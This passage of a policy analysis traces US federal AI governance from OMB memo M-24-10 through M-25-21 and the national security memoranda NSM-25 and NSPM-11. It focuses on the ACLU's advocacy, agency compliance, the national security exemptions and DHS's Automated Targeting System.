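The word "principal" narrows the definition. Suppose a nurse also visits each veteran and writes a report. Under the draft, the model's estimate and the nurse's report would each have been "a basis" for the decision. Under the final text, the department could argue that the nurse's report was the principal basis, so the model was not rights-impacting.

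The list of presumed uses softens this, because it covers AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome. But the chief AI officer can overturn the presumption by showing that the system does not meet the definition, so the definition's narrower wording applies in disputed cases. Young moved partway toward SIIA's proposal to exclude AI that plays only a minor part in a decision, but she left the two phrases inconsistent.

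The list grew from eleven groups of uses to fourteen. Young added face recognition that scans crowds in public places and the copying of a person's voice or likeness without consent. Some commenters wanted OMB to ban predictive policing and emotion recognition, but OMB preferred to let agencies weigh the risks and benefits of each use.

The ACLU did not get what it wanted on explanations, because the memo only requires agencies to follow existing rules. It had more success on waivers. Commenters feared that chief AI officers had too much discretion, so OMB required agencies to publish their reasons for waivers, although the same officers still certify their own waivers each year.

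In its statement on the memo, the ACLU praised the broad range of AI uses presumed to affect rights or safety and the new openness about waivers, but said that exceptions and waivers for national security and law enforcement "significantly undercut" the protections. Cody Venzke, the ACLU's senior policy counsel, called the memo "an important step, but only a step," and said that harmful AI in national security agencies and state governments remained largely unchecked.

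The ACLU's statement was too generous in describing the definition as covering effects on communities, because Young had removed that word from the draft. This could matter for a program that sends patrols to a neighborhood without singling anyone out. Crime forecasting is on the list of presumed uses, but an agency officer could now argue that the forecasting does not concern a specific individual.

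The complaint about law enforcement also needs a qualification. The exception for sensitive information lets an agency keep a face recognition tool out of its public inventory, but does not excuse the agency from testing it. However, the omission prevents outsiders from checking whether the agency tested the tool.

### The first deadline

By December 16, 2024, two weeks after the deadline, agencies had reported more than 1,700 uses of AI, according to the government's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*. They classified 227 of these as rights-impacting, safety-impacting or both. Of those 227, 206 had received extensions of up to a year, so at most 21 had to meet the original deadline.

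Many agencies sought extensions to finish work they had already started, so the number of extensions makes noncompliance look more widespread than it was. *AI in Action*, another federal summary, reported that by the same date agencies had completed impact assessments for more than 80 percent of such uses. If both counts refer to the same 227 systems, at least 160 of those with extensions already had an assessment. Independent evaluation was one of the practices for which agencies most often sought more time.

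The totals in the *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* later rose to 2,133 uses, 351 of them rights- or safety-impacting. The 206 extensions come from the earlier count. A full one-year extension would have run until December 2025, but OMB had replaced the memo by then.

### The March 2025 letter

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 at the start of his second term. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explains that the revocation did not cancel the actions agencies had taken under the order. M-24-10 therefore remained in force. On January 23, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14179. It directed OMB to revise the memo to fit a policy of sustaining and enhancing American dominance in AI, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* (2025).

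On March 6, the ACLU (2025) and twelve other groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the National Urban League, wrote to OMB's new director, Russell Vought. They asked him to keep the use case inventories and the minimum practices, for three reasons:

- The government already used AI in decisions about people's lives, and openness and risk checks would help prevent abuses.
- Federal law required these provisions.
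- Trump had established their predecessors in his first term.

The legal argument is strong for the inventories, which the Advancing American AI Act expressly requires, and weaker for the minimum practices. The AI in Government Act required OMB to identify best practices for reducing discrimination, but OMB might satisfy that by issuing recommendations, without ordering agencies to stop using a system that fails.

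The ACLU's appeal to Trump's own record was shrewd and mostly fair. His December 2020 order on trustworthy AI had created the first inventories and directed agencies to use AI where its benefits significantly outweighed its risks. The ACLU also relied on a 2020 OMB memo about public trust, but that memo mainly concerned how agencies regulate AI outside the government.

The letter made arguments that the new administration might accept. The groups called harmful AI a waste of taxpayers' money and listed censorship of protected speech first among their examples. They also suggested making the inventories machine-readable.

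### What Vought kept and dropped

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), also known as M-25-21, replaced M-24-10 on April 3. Vought told agencies to adopt AI faster and cut unnecessary bureaucracy but kept most of the minimum practices. Agencies still had to test systems before using them, write impact assessments, have someone outside the development team review them, monitor the results, train staff, provide human oversight and offer appeals. They had 365 days to do this or stop using the AI.

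Vought merged rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI into a single category, high-impact AI. He kept the phrase "principal basis," the two grounds for waivers, and the duty to publish both waivers and any decision that a listed use is not high-impact.

Vought weakened the protections for individuals most. He dropped the duty to notify people of adverse decisions. He also dropped the opt-out, though participants in pilot programs should still be able to leave when possible. The veteran in the example could still appeal a cut in her hours "when appropriate," but the department would not have to tell her that a model had caused it.

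He also removed the express requirement to test for disparities between demographic groups and reduce them. Agencies must still describe any data about protected groups, record possible effects on civil rights, and plan how to reduce harms such as unlawful discrimination. An agency could do all of that without comparing error rates for Black and white applicants. He replaced the duty to consult affected communities with a duty to let users and the public submit feedback where appropriate.

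The list of presumed uses also shrank. Vought's list omits four of the eight uses that the March letter gave as examples deserving protection: detecting emotions, copying a person's likeness, monitoring schoolchildren, and making child welfare decisions. These uses can still meet the general definition, but an agency no longer has to justify treating them as harmless.

Vought also moved some decisions to lower-level officials. Only the chief AI officer could overturn a presumption under M-24-10, but the new memo lets "an appropriate agency official" do it by notifying the chief AI officer in writing. Agencies are also supposed to let officials accept risks at the lowest appropriate level. The official who decides that a tool is not high-impact may therefore be the one who wants to use it.

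The ACLU nevertheless received the memo fairly well. Venzke welcomed its recognition that AI must "work for the American people," and the organization listed the testing, assessments, monitoring, appeals and human oversight that remained. It objected to the loss of notice but did not mention the opt-out or the disparity tests.

The mild reaction makes sense given what the ACLU had asked for a month earlier. Vought had kept the inventories and most of the practices, which he could have reduced to advice. But the ACLU had argued for years that agencies should look for discrimination before a system harms anyone, and losing the disparity tests was at least as serious as losing notice.

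### The April 2026 deadline

By September 30, 2025, agencies had to publish plans for complying with the new memo, but FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology, found only about 20.

The deadline for the minimum practices was April 3, 2026. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* and found very uneven results.

The Department of Veterans Affairs had the most to do among the agencies that gave details. It filled in the compliance information for 90 high-impact uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams, and withdrew or retired four others. The Labor Department reported one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information. NASA also had one and said the proper safeguards were in place, but its inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review.

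Other agencies instead reclassified tools as not high-impact. The Energy Department did this with two Microsoft Copilot tools, and the Environmental Protection Agency with a records management system. These changes are probably reasonable, since a general office assistant is rarely the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights, but reclassifying a more dangerous tool would also exempt it from the rules.

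The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Health and Human Services, Commerce, and Transportation had posted no updated inventories and did not reply to FedScoop. They may still have followed the minimum practices, but the public could not check. These departments include the agencies that do much of the policing and immigration enforcement that had worried the ACLU from the beginning.

Waivers, which the ACLU had expected agencies to abuse, were rare. FedScoop found one at the Energy Department, for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that the department did not consider high-impact. An agency has little reason to write and publish a waiver if it can decide that the tool falls outside the rules.

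Arguments about classification continued through 2026. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reported that the Small Business Administration had listed no high-impact uses, and that in September its inspector general said it needed better classifications. *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (Alder, 2026) reported that the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring, considered AI that helps evaluate job applicants probably not high-impact. Vought's list expressly includes screening applicants for federal jobs, so the two positions are compatible only if the AI's output is not the principal basis for the hiring decision. SIIA and the ACLU had the same dispute, and the narrower wording favors the agency.

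Human review also requires enough staff. In October, an Agriculture Department technology official said that staff cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop, according to *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026). Vought's memo requires suitable human oversight of every high-impact use, so an agency that can't provide it must get a waiver or stop that use.

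### Homeland Security

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) uses some of the most intrusive tools in the civilian government. One is Mobile Fortify, an app that lets agents photograph people and check their identities against a database. FedScoop described it as a high-impact use already in operation.

Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, argues that the department keeps other tools out of the stricter category by noting that a human reviews their output. Froude works for the legal group Democracy Forward but was giving her own view. Vought's text partly supports her, because under it a tool can count as high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision. But DHS could argue that its officers rely mainly on other evidence. To make that case honestly, it would need to show how often officers reject the software's suggestions.

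Reviewers disagreed about the department's inventory. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found in February 2026 that the January inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). That finding came before the April deadline, so it can't show whether DHS met the deadline. In October, *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argued that DHS and Immigration and Customs Enforcement had failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards. Even a complete inventory can be uninformative, and EconoTimes noted that the entries contained little about how well the immigration tools perform.

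That same month DHS updated its internal AI policy. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* that the new version lets the chief AI officer waive any of its requirements, including the bans on certain uses. DHS cannot waive OMB's rules this way, but the bans are DHS's own, and OMB's memo contains none.

### How long the inventories will last

The inventories are still growing. Froude cites a report that agencies listed more than 3,000 uses for 2025. The inventories also have firmer legal support than the minimum practices, which OMB can rewrite at any time. The *2025 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* cites the Advancing American AI Act, Trump's 2020 order and Vought's memo as its basis. The Act, as passed in December 2022, requires inventories for five years, so the statutory duty will lapse around the start of 2028 unless Congress extends it.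 After that, the inventories would depend on the order and the memo, and a president can withdraw both. The separate duty to publish compliance plans every two years runs until 2036.

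## The ACLU's case against exempting national security agencies

Executive Order 14110 and the OMB memo contain three overlapping exemptions for national security. Section 10.1(i) of the order required OMB's guidance to exclude AI used as a component of a national security system, and Young's memo did so, whichever agency ran the system. Federal information security law limits that category to systems that handle classified information or serve intelligence, codebreaking, military command, weapons or similar missions. Ordinary payroll software does not qualify, even at a military or intelligence agency.

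The other two exemptions depended on the agency. Intelligence agencies, such as the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the intelligence parts of the FBI, did not have to inventory their AI or follow the minimum practices. The Defense Department was exempt only from listing its uses individually.

| AI use | Listed individually in a public inventory? | Minimum practices under M-24-10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
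| Part of a national security system, at any agency | No | Not required |
| Other AI at an intelligence agency | No | Encouraged but not required |
| Other AI at the Defense Department, outside its intelligence agencies | No, but the department publishes yearly totals | Required |
| Other AI at a civilian agency | Yes, with exceptions | Required |

The FBI's criminal investigators might therefore have to test face recognition software before using it, while its intelligence staff would not have to test the same software.

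### The two-tier argument

Patrick Toomey, deputy director of the ACLU's National Security Project, raised the issue at a Senate forum on AI on December 6, 2023, the day after the ACLU sent OMB its comments. In *Statement of Patrick Toomey*, Toomey (2023) objected to a "two-tiered approach" in which most agencies would get firm rules while national security agencies got a separate policy that nobody had written yet. He considered this backwards because these agencies decide whom to watch, search, detain or put on a watchlist, and he said these decisions fall hardest on immigrants and on racial and religious minorities.

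Most of Toomey's evidence concerned what agencies were building or buying. The NSA was seeking "ubiquitous AI integration in each stage of the intelligence cycle," and he thought it might use AI to help pick surveillance targets and process intercepted calls. A research program called Janus aimed to recognize millions of faces in video, some from more than half a mile away. DHS bought tools that were supposed to detect sentiment in social media posts and give people risk scores. Reviews of the department's social media monitoring, including one by OMB, had found little proof that it worked.

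These examples show that the agencies' AI could do serious harm, but not all of them show that the exemptions were to blame. Young's list of presumed uses already included face matching and social media monitoring by police and immigration officials. The parts of DHS that aren't intelligence agencies would have had to follow the minimum practices for such tools unless the tools were part of a national security system.

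In its comments to OMB, the ACLU also called Young's statement that other policies governed the exempt systems "a significant overstatement." The intelligence agencies had six general ethical principles, including a commitment to transparency, but the public had seen little evidence of it. The Defense Department had just released a toolkit for responsible AI, but its staff did not have to use it.

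The criticism is fair for surveillance and watchlists but weaker for weapons, because Young's final memo also referred to Defense Department Directive 3000.09, a binding policy on autonomous weapons. That directive would not help someone whom an algorithm had wrongly labeled a terrorist.

Toomey noted that even the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created to study how the country should adopt AI, had recommended stronger safeguards. In 2021 it urged national security agencies to assess how their AI would affect free expression, equal protection and privacy. He said the agencies had ignored this advice.

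The ACLU wanted national security agencies to follow the same protections as other agencies wherever possible, especially for AI that affects people in the United States. It would have let an agency depart from them for a specific use if national security strictly required it and people inside and outside the agency reviewed the decision. Toomey also wanted these exceptions to be public.

### The Automated Targeting System

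Toomey's first example was the Automated Targeting System, which DHS uses to decide which travelers to examine more closely. It applies secret rules to biographical and other data to assess whether someone threatens national security. Officers may then hold the person at the border for a long time or conduct an intrusive search, and officials may refuse a visa without explaining why. DHS also uses the system to vet people seeking immigration benefits, look for fraud, and find cases for revoking citizenship.

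According to Toomey, DHS had not told the public how the system makes its predictions or how reliable they are, and it did not notify the people it flagged. He was particularly concerned about the use of terrorism watchlists, because some of them consist mostly or disproportionately of Muslims.

Toomey did not establish that the exemption covered this system. Customs and Border Protection, which runs it, is not an intelligence agency, so the exemption would apply only if DHS considered the system a national security system. DHS might also have relied on Young's exclusion for human-defined rules if officials wrote the secret rules themselves rather than deriving them from past data.

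If the system is AI and DHS does not call it a national security system, the minimum practices apply. Young's list of presumed uses includes immigration-related risk assessments of people who intend to travel to the United States. DHS would have to state what the system is meant to predict and whether its data can support that prediction. Watchlists are a doubtful source of data, because a system that learns to predict who is on a watchlist will repeat any mistakes made in compiling it.

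DHS would also have to test the system in realistic conditions, which matters because even a low error rate can produce many false alarms. Suppose the system screens a million travelers, ten of whom are dangerous. If it catches all ten but wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else, about 10,000 harmless people come under suspicion, and only about one flagged traveler in a thousand is dangerous. The overall rate can also hide large differences between groups. If 100,000 of the travelers belong to a religious minority and the system wrongly flags 4 percent of them, that group makes up a tenth of the travelers but about 40 percent of the false alarms.

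The usual independent review, yearly retests and staff training would follow. Notice and appeals would probably have helped travelers less, because Young let agencies protect sensitive law enforcement and national security information, and a traveler can hardly opt out of border screening. So the main loss from an exemption would be the testing. DHS could do that testing, and have officials with security clearances check it, without revealing the rules to the people it is trying to catch.

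### What OMB could have covered

The ACLU argued that OMB had exempted more than the law required. Biden's order excluded national security systems, but not intelligence or defense agencies themselves. The Advancing American AI Act excused the Defense Department only from the inventories. It excluded intelligence agencies from its provisions more generally, but the ACLU found nothing in it that expressly exempted them from the minimum practices. The ACLU concluded that OMB could at least apply those practices to intelligence and defense AI that was not part of a national security system.

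OMB had already done this for the Defense Department, so the disagreement was about the intelligence agencies. In its March 2024 reply to commenters, OMB said that none of the Act's requirements or powers applied to them. It also cited the order's instruction to leave out national security systems.

This reply does not fully answer the ACLU. The instruction OMB quoted concerned systems, not agencies. OMB also relied on the AI in Government Act for its power to stop agencies from using noncompliant AI, and that law defines "agency" to include establishments throughout the executive branch. OMB's position on the inventories was stronger, because the Act that created them did not apply to intelligence agencies.

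But the ACLU would have gained little by winning this argument. Most of an intelligence agency's important AI supports intelligence work, which makes it part of a national security system. OMB could have regulated the NSA's hiring software, but probably not the tools that help the agency choose whom to monitor. The ACLU seems to have understood this, because it also urged Biden and Congress to revisit any legal limits on OMB.

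The ACLU made a more practical request that agencies report and justify their use of the national security label. It feared that agencies would use the label to exempt ordinary policing and immigration tools. Other commenters worried that an agency could exempt a system that had only a trivial national security purpose.

OMB answered that the label was "not a determination for an agency to make lightly," because federal law limits it and such systems must meet strict cybersecurity rules. Those rules give an agency a reason not to use the label casually, but they cover protection from intruders, not whether a system treats travelers fairly. An agency could have sent OMB a classified list of its systems, so secrecy was not a good reason to refuse this request.

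### The case for separate rules

OMB defended the exemptions mostly in terms of its legal authority. Biden (2024) gave broader reasons for separate rules in *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*. He said that national security agencies have different missions and legal powers, and that their rules must protect classified information and respect the president's authority over military operations. He also warned that the country could fall behind its rivals if it adopted AI slowly.

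Some of OMB's practices would make no sense for these agencies. The Army cannot consult enemy soldiers about software that locates their artillery, and the NSA cannot notify a foreign spy that an algorithm selected his phone calls. A detailed public inventory could also help an adversary learn what the United States can detect.

The ACLU answers that an agency can drop those practices and keep the rest. This argument is convincing for testing, since a commander also needs to know whether a targeting tool works. OMB's existing waivers could have covered the exceptions.

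The ACLU's proposal is less convincing as a way to run a large bureaucracy, because agencies would have to justify the same exception many times for similar systems. A standing rule exempting agencies from notifying the targets of foreign intelligence would achieve the same result with less work. The ACLU also asked OMB for external oversight without naming a body that should provide it.

National security uses are also hard to separate from domestic ones. A co-author of the Blueprint wrote in Just Security, an online forum on law and security, that the two have always blurred, particularly at the border. A blanket exemption is therefore risky, because a border agency may use one system for both counterterrorism and routine immigration work.

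### The ACLU's records requests

The ACLU also sought records from the agencies under the Freedom of Information Act. In *National Security AI FOIA*, the ACLU (2021) asked nine agencies, including the CIA, the NSA, the FBI and DHS, for records on their use of AI. It then filed a narrower request on March 7, 2024, and sued on April 25. In its complaint, the ACLU (2024) stated that none of the defendant agencies had released any records, although the law gives them 20 working days to respond.

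The ACLU wanted an October 2022 evaluation in which the inspectors general of the NSA and the Defense Department examined the NSA's use of AI, according to FedScoop's *ACLU seeks AI records from NSA, Defense Department in new lawsuit*. It also wanted the NSA's AI roadmaps and records of proposed uses. Toomey had already asked in his Senate statement for a declassified version of the evaluation.

The ACLU's argument lacked evidence of how well the NSA's tools worked and what safeguards the agency used. The evaluation could provide that evidence. An inventory might not have revealed it, but would have given the public a starting point without a lawsuit.

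### The 2024 letter and Biden's framework

Biden's order called for a separate memorandum on national security AI. In the summer of 2024, the ACLU and eleven other organizations wrote to the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, and another White House official, asking the White House to use M-24-10 as the baseline for the memorandum. The Brennan Center posted the letter.

The groups wanted the government to disclose which systems the new rules covered and publish unclassified summaries of how it used them. They asked for regular reports to Congress and to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal watchdog. They also wanted waivers granted only when strictly necessary and for a limited time. They said national security agencies should not "grade [their] own homework on AI," and their letter asked for more outside oversight than the ACLU's comments had.

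The groups also wanted the government to ban or heavily restrict many uses of AI, including mass surveillance, emotion recognition, predictive policing, immigration enforcement and the selection of military targets. This went much further than applying OMB's rules, because M-24-10 did not ban any category of AI outright.

Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 on October 24, 2024. Stars and Stripes (2024), a newspaper for the US military, reported that Sullivan called it the nation's first strategy for using AI in national security and managing its risks. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) contained the detailed rules. Biden had ordered the framework to be as consistent as possible with OMB's policies, and every federal use of AI was supposed to fall under one or the other.

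| Issue | OMB's M-24-10 | October 2024 framework |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Banned uses | None by category | Nine |
| Risk assessment and realistic testing | Required | Required for high-impact uses |
| Independent review | Required | Required "to the extent practicable" |
| Checks for disparities between groups | Required | Required "if applicable" |
| Notice of adverse decisions and a human appeal | Required, with exceptions | Only for federal personnel and people with job offers |
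| Waivers | No fixed end date; summaries published | One year, renewable; yearly totals published |
| Inventory | Mostly public | High-impact uses reported to the national security adviser |

The framework covered the ACLU's main example, DHS's Automated Targeting System, better than the table might suggest. It presumed AI to be high-impact if the AI significantly influenced whether officials classified someone as a national security threat, when that classification could affect the person's ability to enter the country. It made the same presumption about any use on OMB's list of presumed uses if the use occurred in the United States, affected US persons or bore on immigration. Even if DHS called the Automated Targeting System a national security system, the department would have had to begin following the framework's practices for it by late April 2025.

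A traveler the system flagged would still have had no right to be notified or to appeal. A CIA job applicant would have had more protection, at least once the agency made an offer.

The bans restricted agencies less than they appeared to. Two prohibited only unlawful interference with free speech or legal counsel and unlawful discrimination, which were already illegal. Another prohibited tracking people "based solely" on their exercise of constitutional rights, so an agency could argue that it had a second reason. Agencies could also use AI to detect people's emotions if they had a "lawful and justified reason." The ban on letting AI make the final decision on someone's immigration status was firmer, but an official could still rely heavily on its recommendation.

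The framework's waiver rules were stricter than those in OMB's memo in some ways. A waiver expired after a year unless the chief AI officer renewed it, and the officer had to report it to the head of the department and the national security adviser within three days. But the framework also gave officers an extra ground for waivers, "exceptionally grave damage to national security," and the public would learn only how many waivers there were.

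The ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology said that the memorandum did not go far enough and relied too much on agencies to police themselves (Miller, 2024, *Biden administration's government guardrails for AI face criticism from advocacy groups*). The framework's text largely supports them. An agency's own staff would assess its AI, review the assessment and grant any waiver, and the reports would go to officials who also answered to the president. The Blueprint's co-author was more hopeful, but answered "kind of, maybe" when asked whether the restrictions were meaningful.

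### Trump's 2026 memorandum

National Security Memorandum 25 remained in effect after Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. On June 5, 2026, Trump replaced the memorandum with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also rescinded the associated guidance. These changes eliminated the lists of banned and high-impact uses for agencies, along with the minimum practices that went with them.

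Trump argued that earlier administrations had slowed AI adoption through "undue bureaucracy" and had left the military dependent on single vendors. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) presented the memorandum as a way to get advanced AI to the military and intelligence agencies while ensuring that they used it responsibly.

The memorandum bars agencies from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance. Agencies must test systems for security and reliability, and commanders and agency heads remain responsible for protecting civil liberties. Trump also wanted contracts to ensure that no company could disable a system or block its use without the government's approval. Such terms protect soldiers who depend on the system, but they could also stop a company from cutting off an agency it believes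 is misusing its product.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a digital rights group that had signed the 2024 letter, criticized the change in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). EPIC argued that the memorandum "pays lip service" to civil liberties without telling agencies how to protect them. It also objected to the memorandum's reference to the privacy of "American citizens," because constitutional and privacy protections also cover many noncitizens. That wording matters for border screening, where many of the people affected are not citizens.

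Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, saw the memorandum instead as part of a "more cautious, custodial stance" toward AI. The memorandum's demands for reliable and controllable systems give this reading some support. But its caution is mainly about AI that fails or that a vendor can switch off. EPIC is right that it contains much less about people whom a working system wrongly identifies as a threat.

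Trump gave OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems until early September 2026 to issue new governance rules, and told them to make the rules as consistent as appropriate with M-25-21, Vought's memo for civilian agencies. Rules modeled on that memo would require DHS to assess and test the Automated Targeting System if it were high-impact AI in a national security system. They would not expressly require DHS to check whether the system wrongly flags Muslim travelers more often than others.
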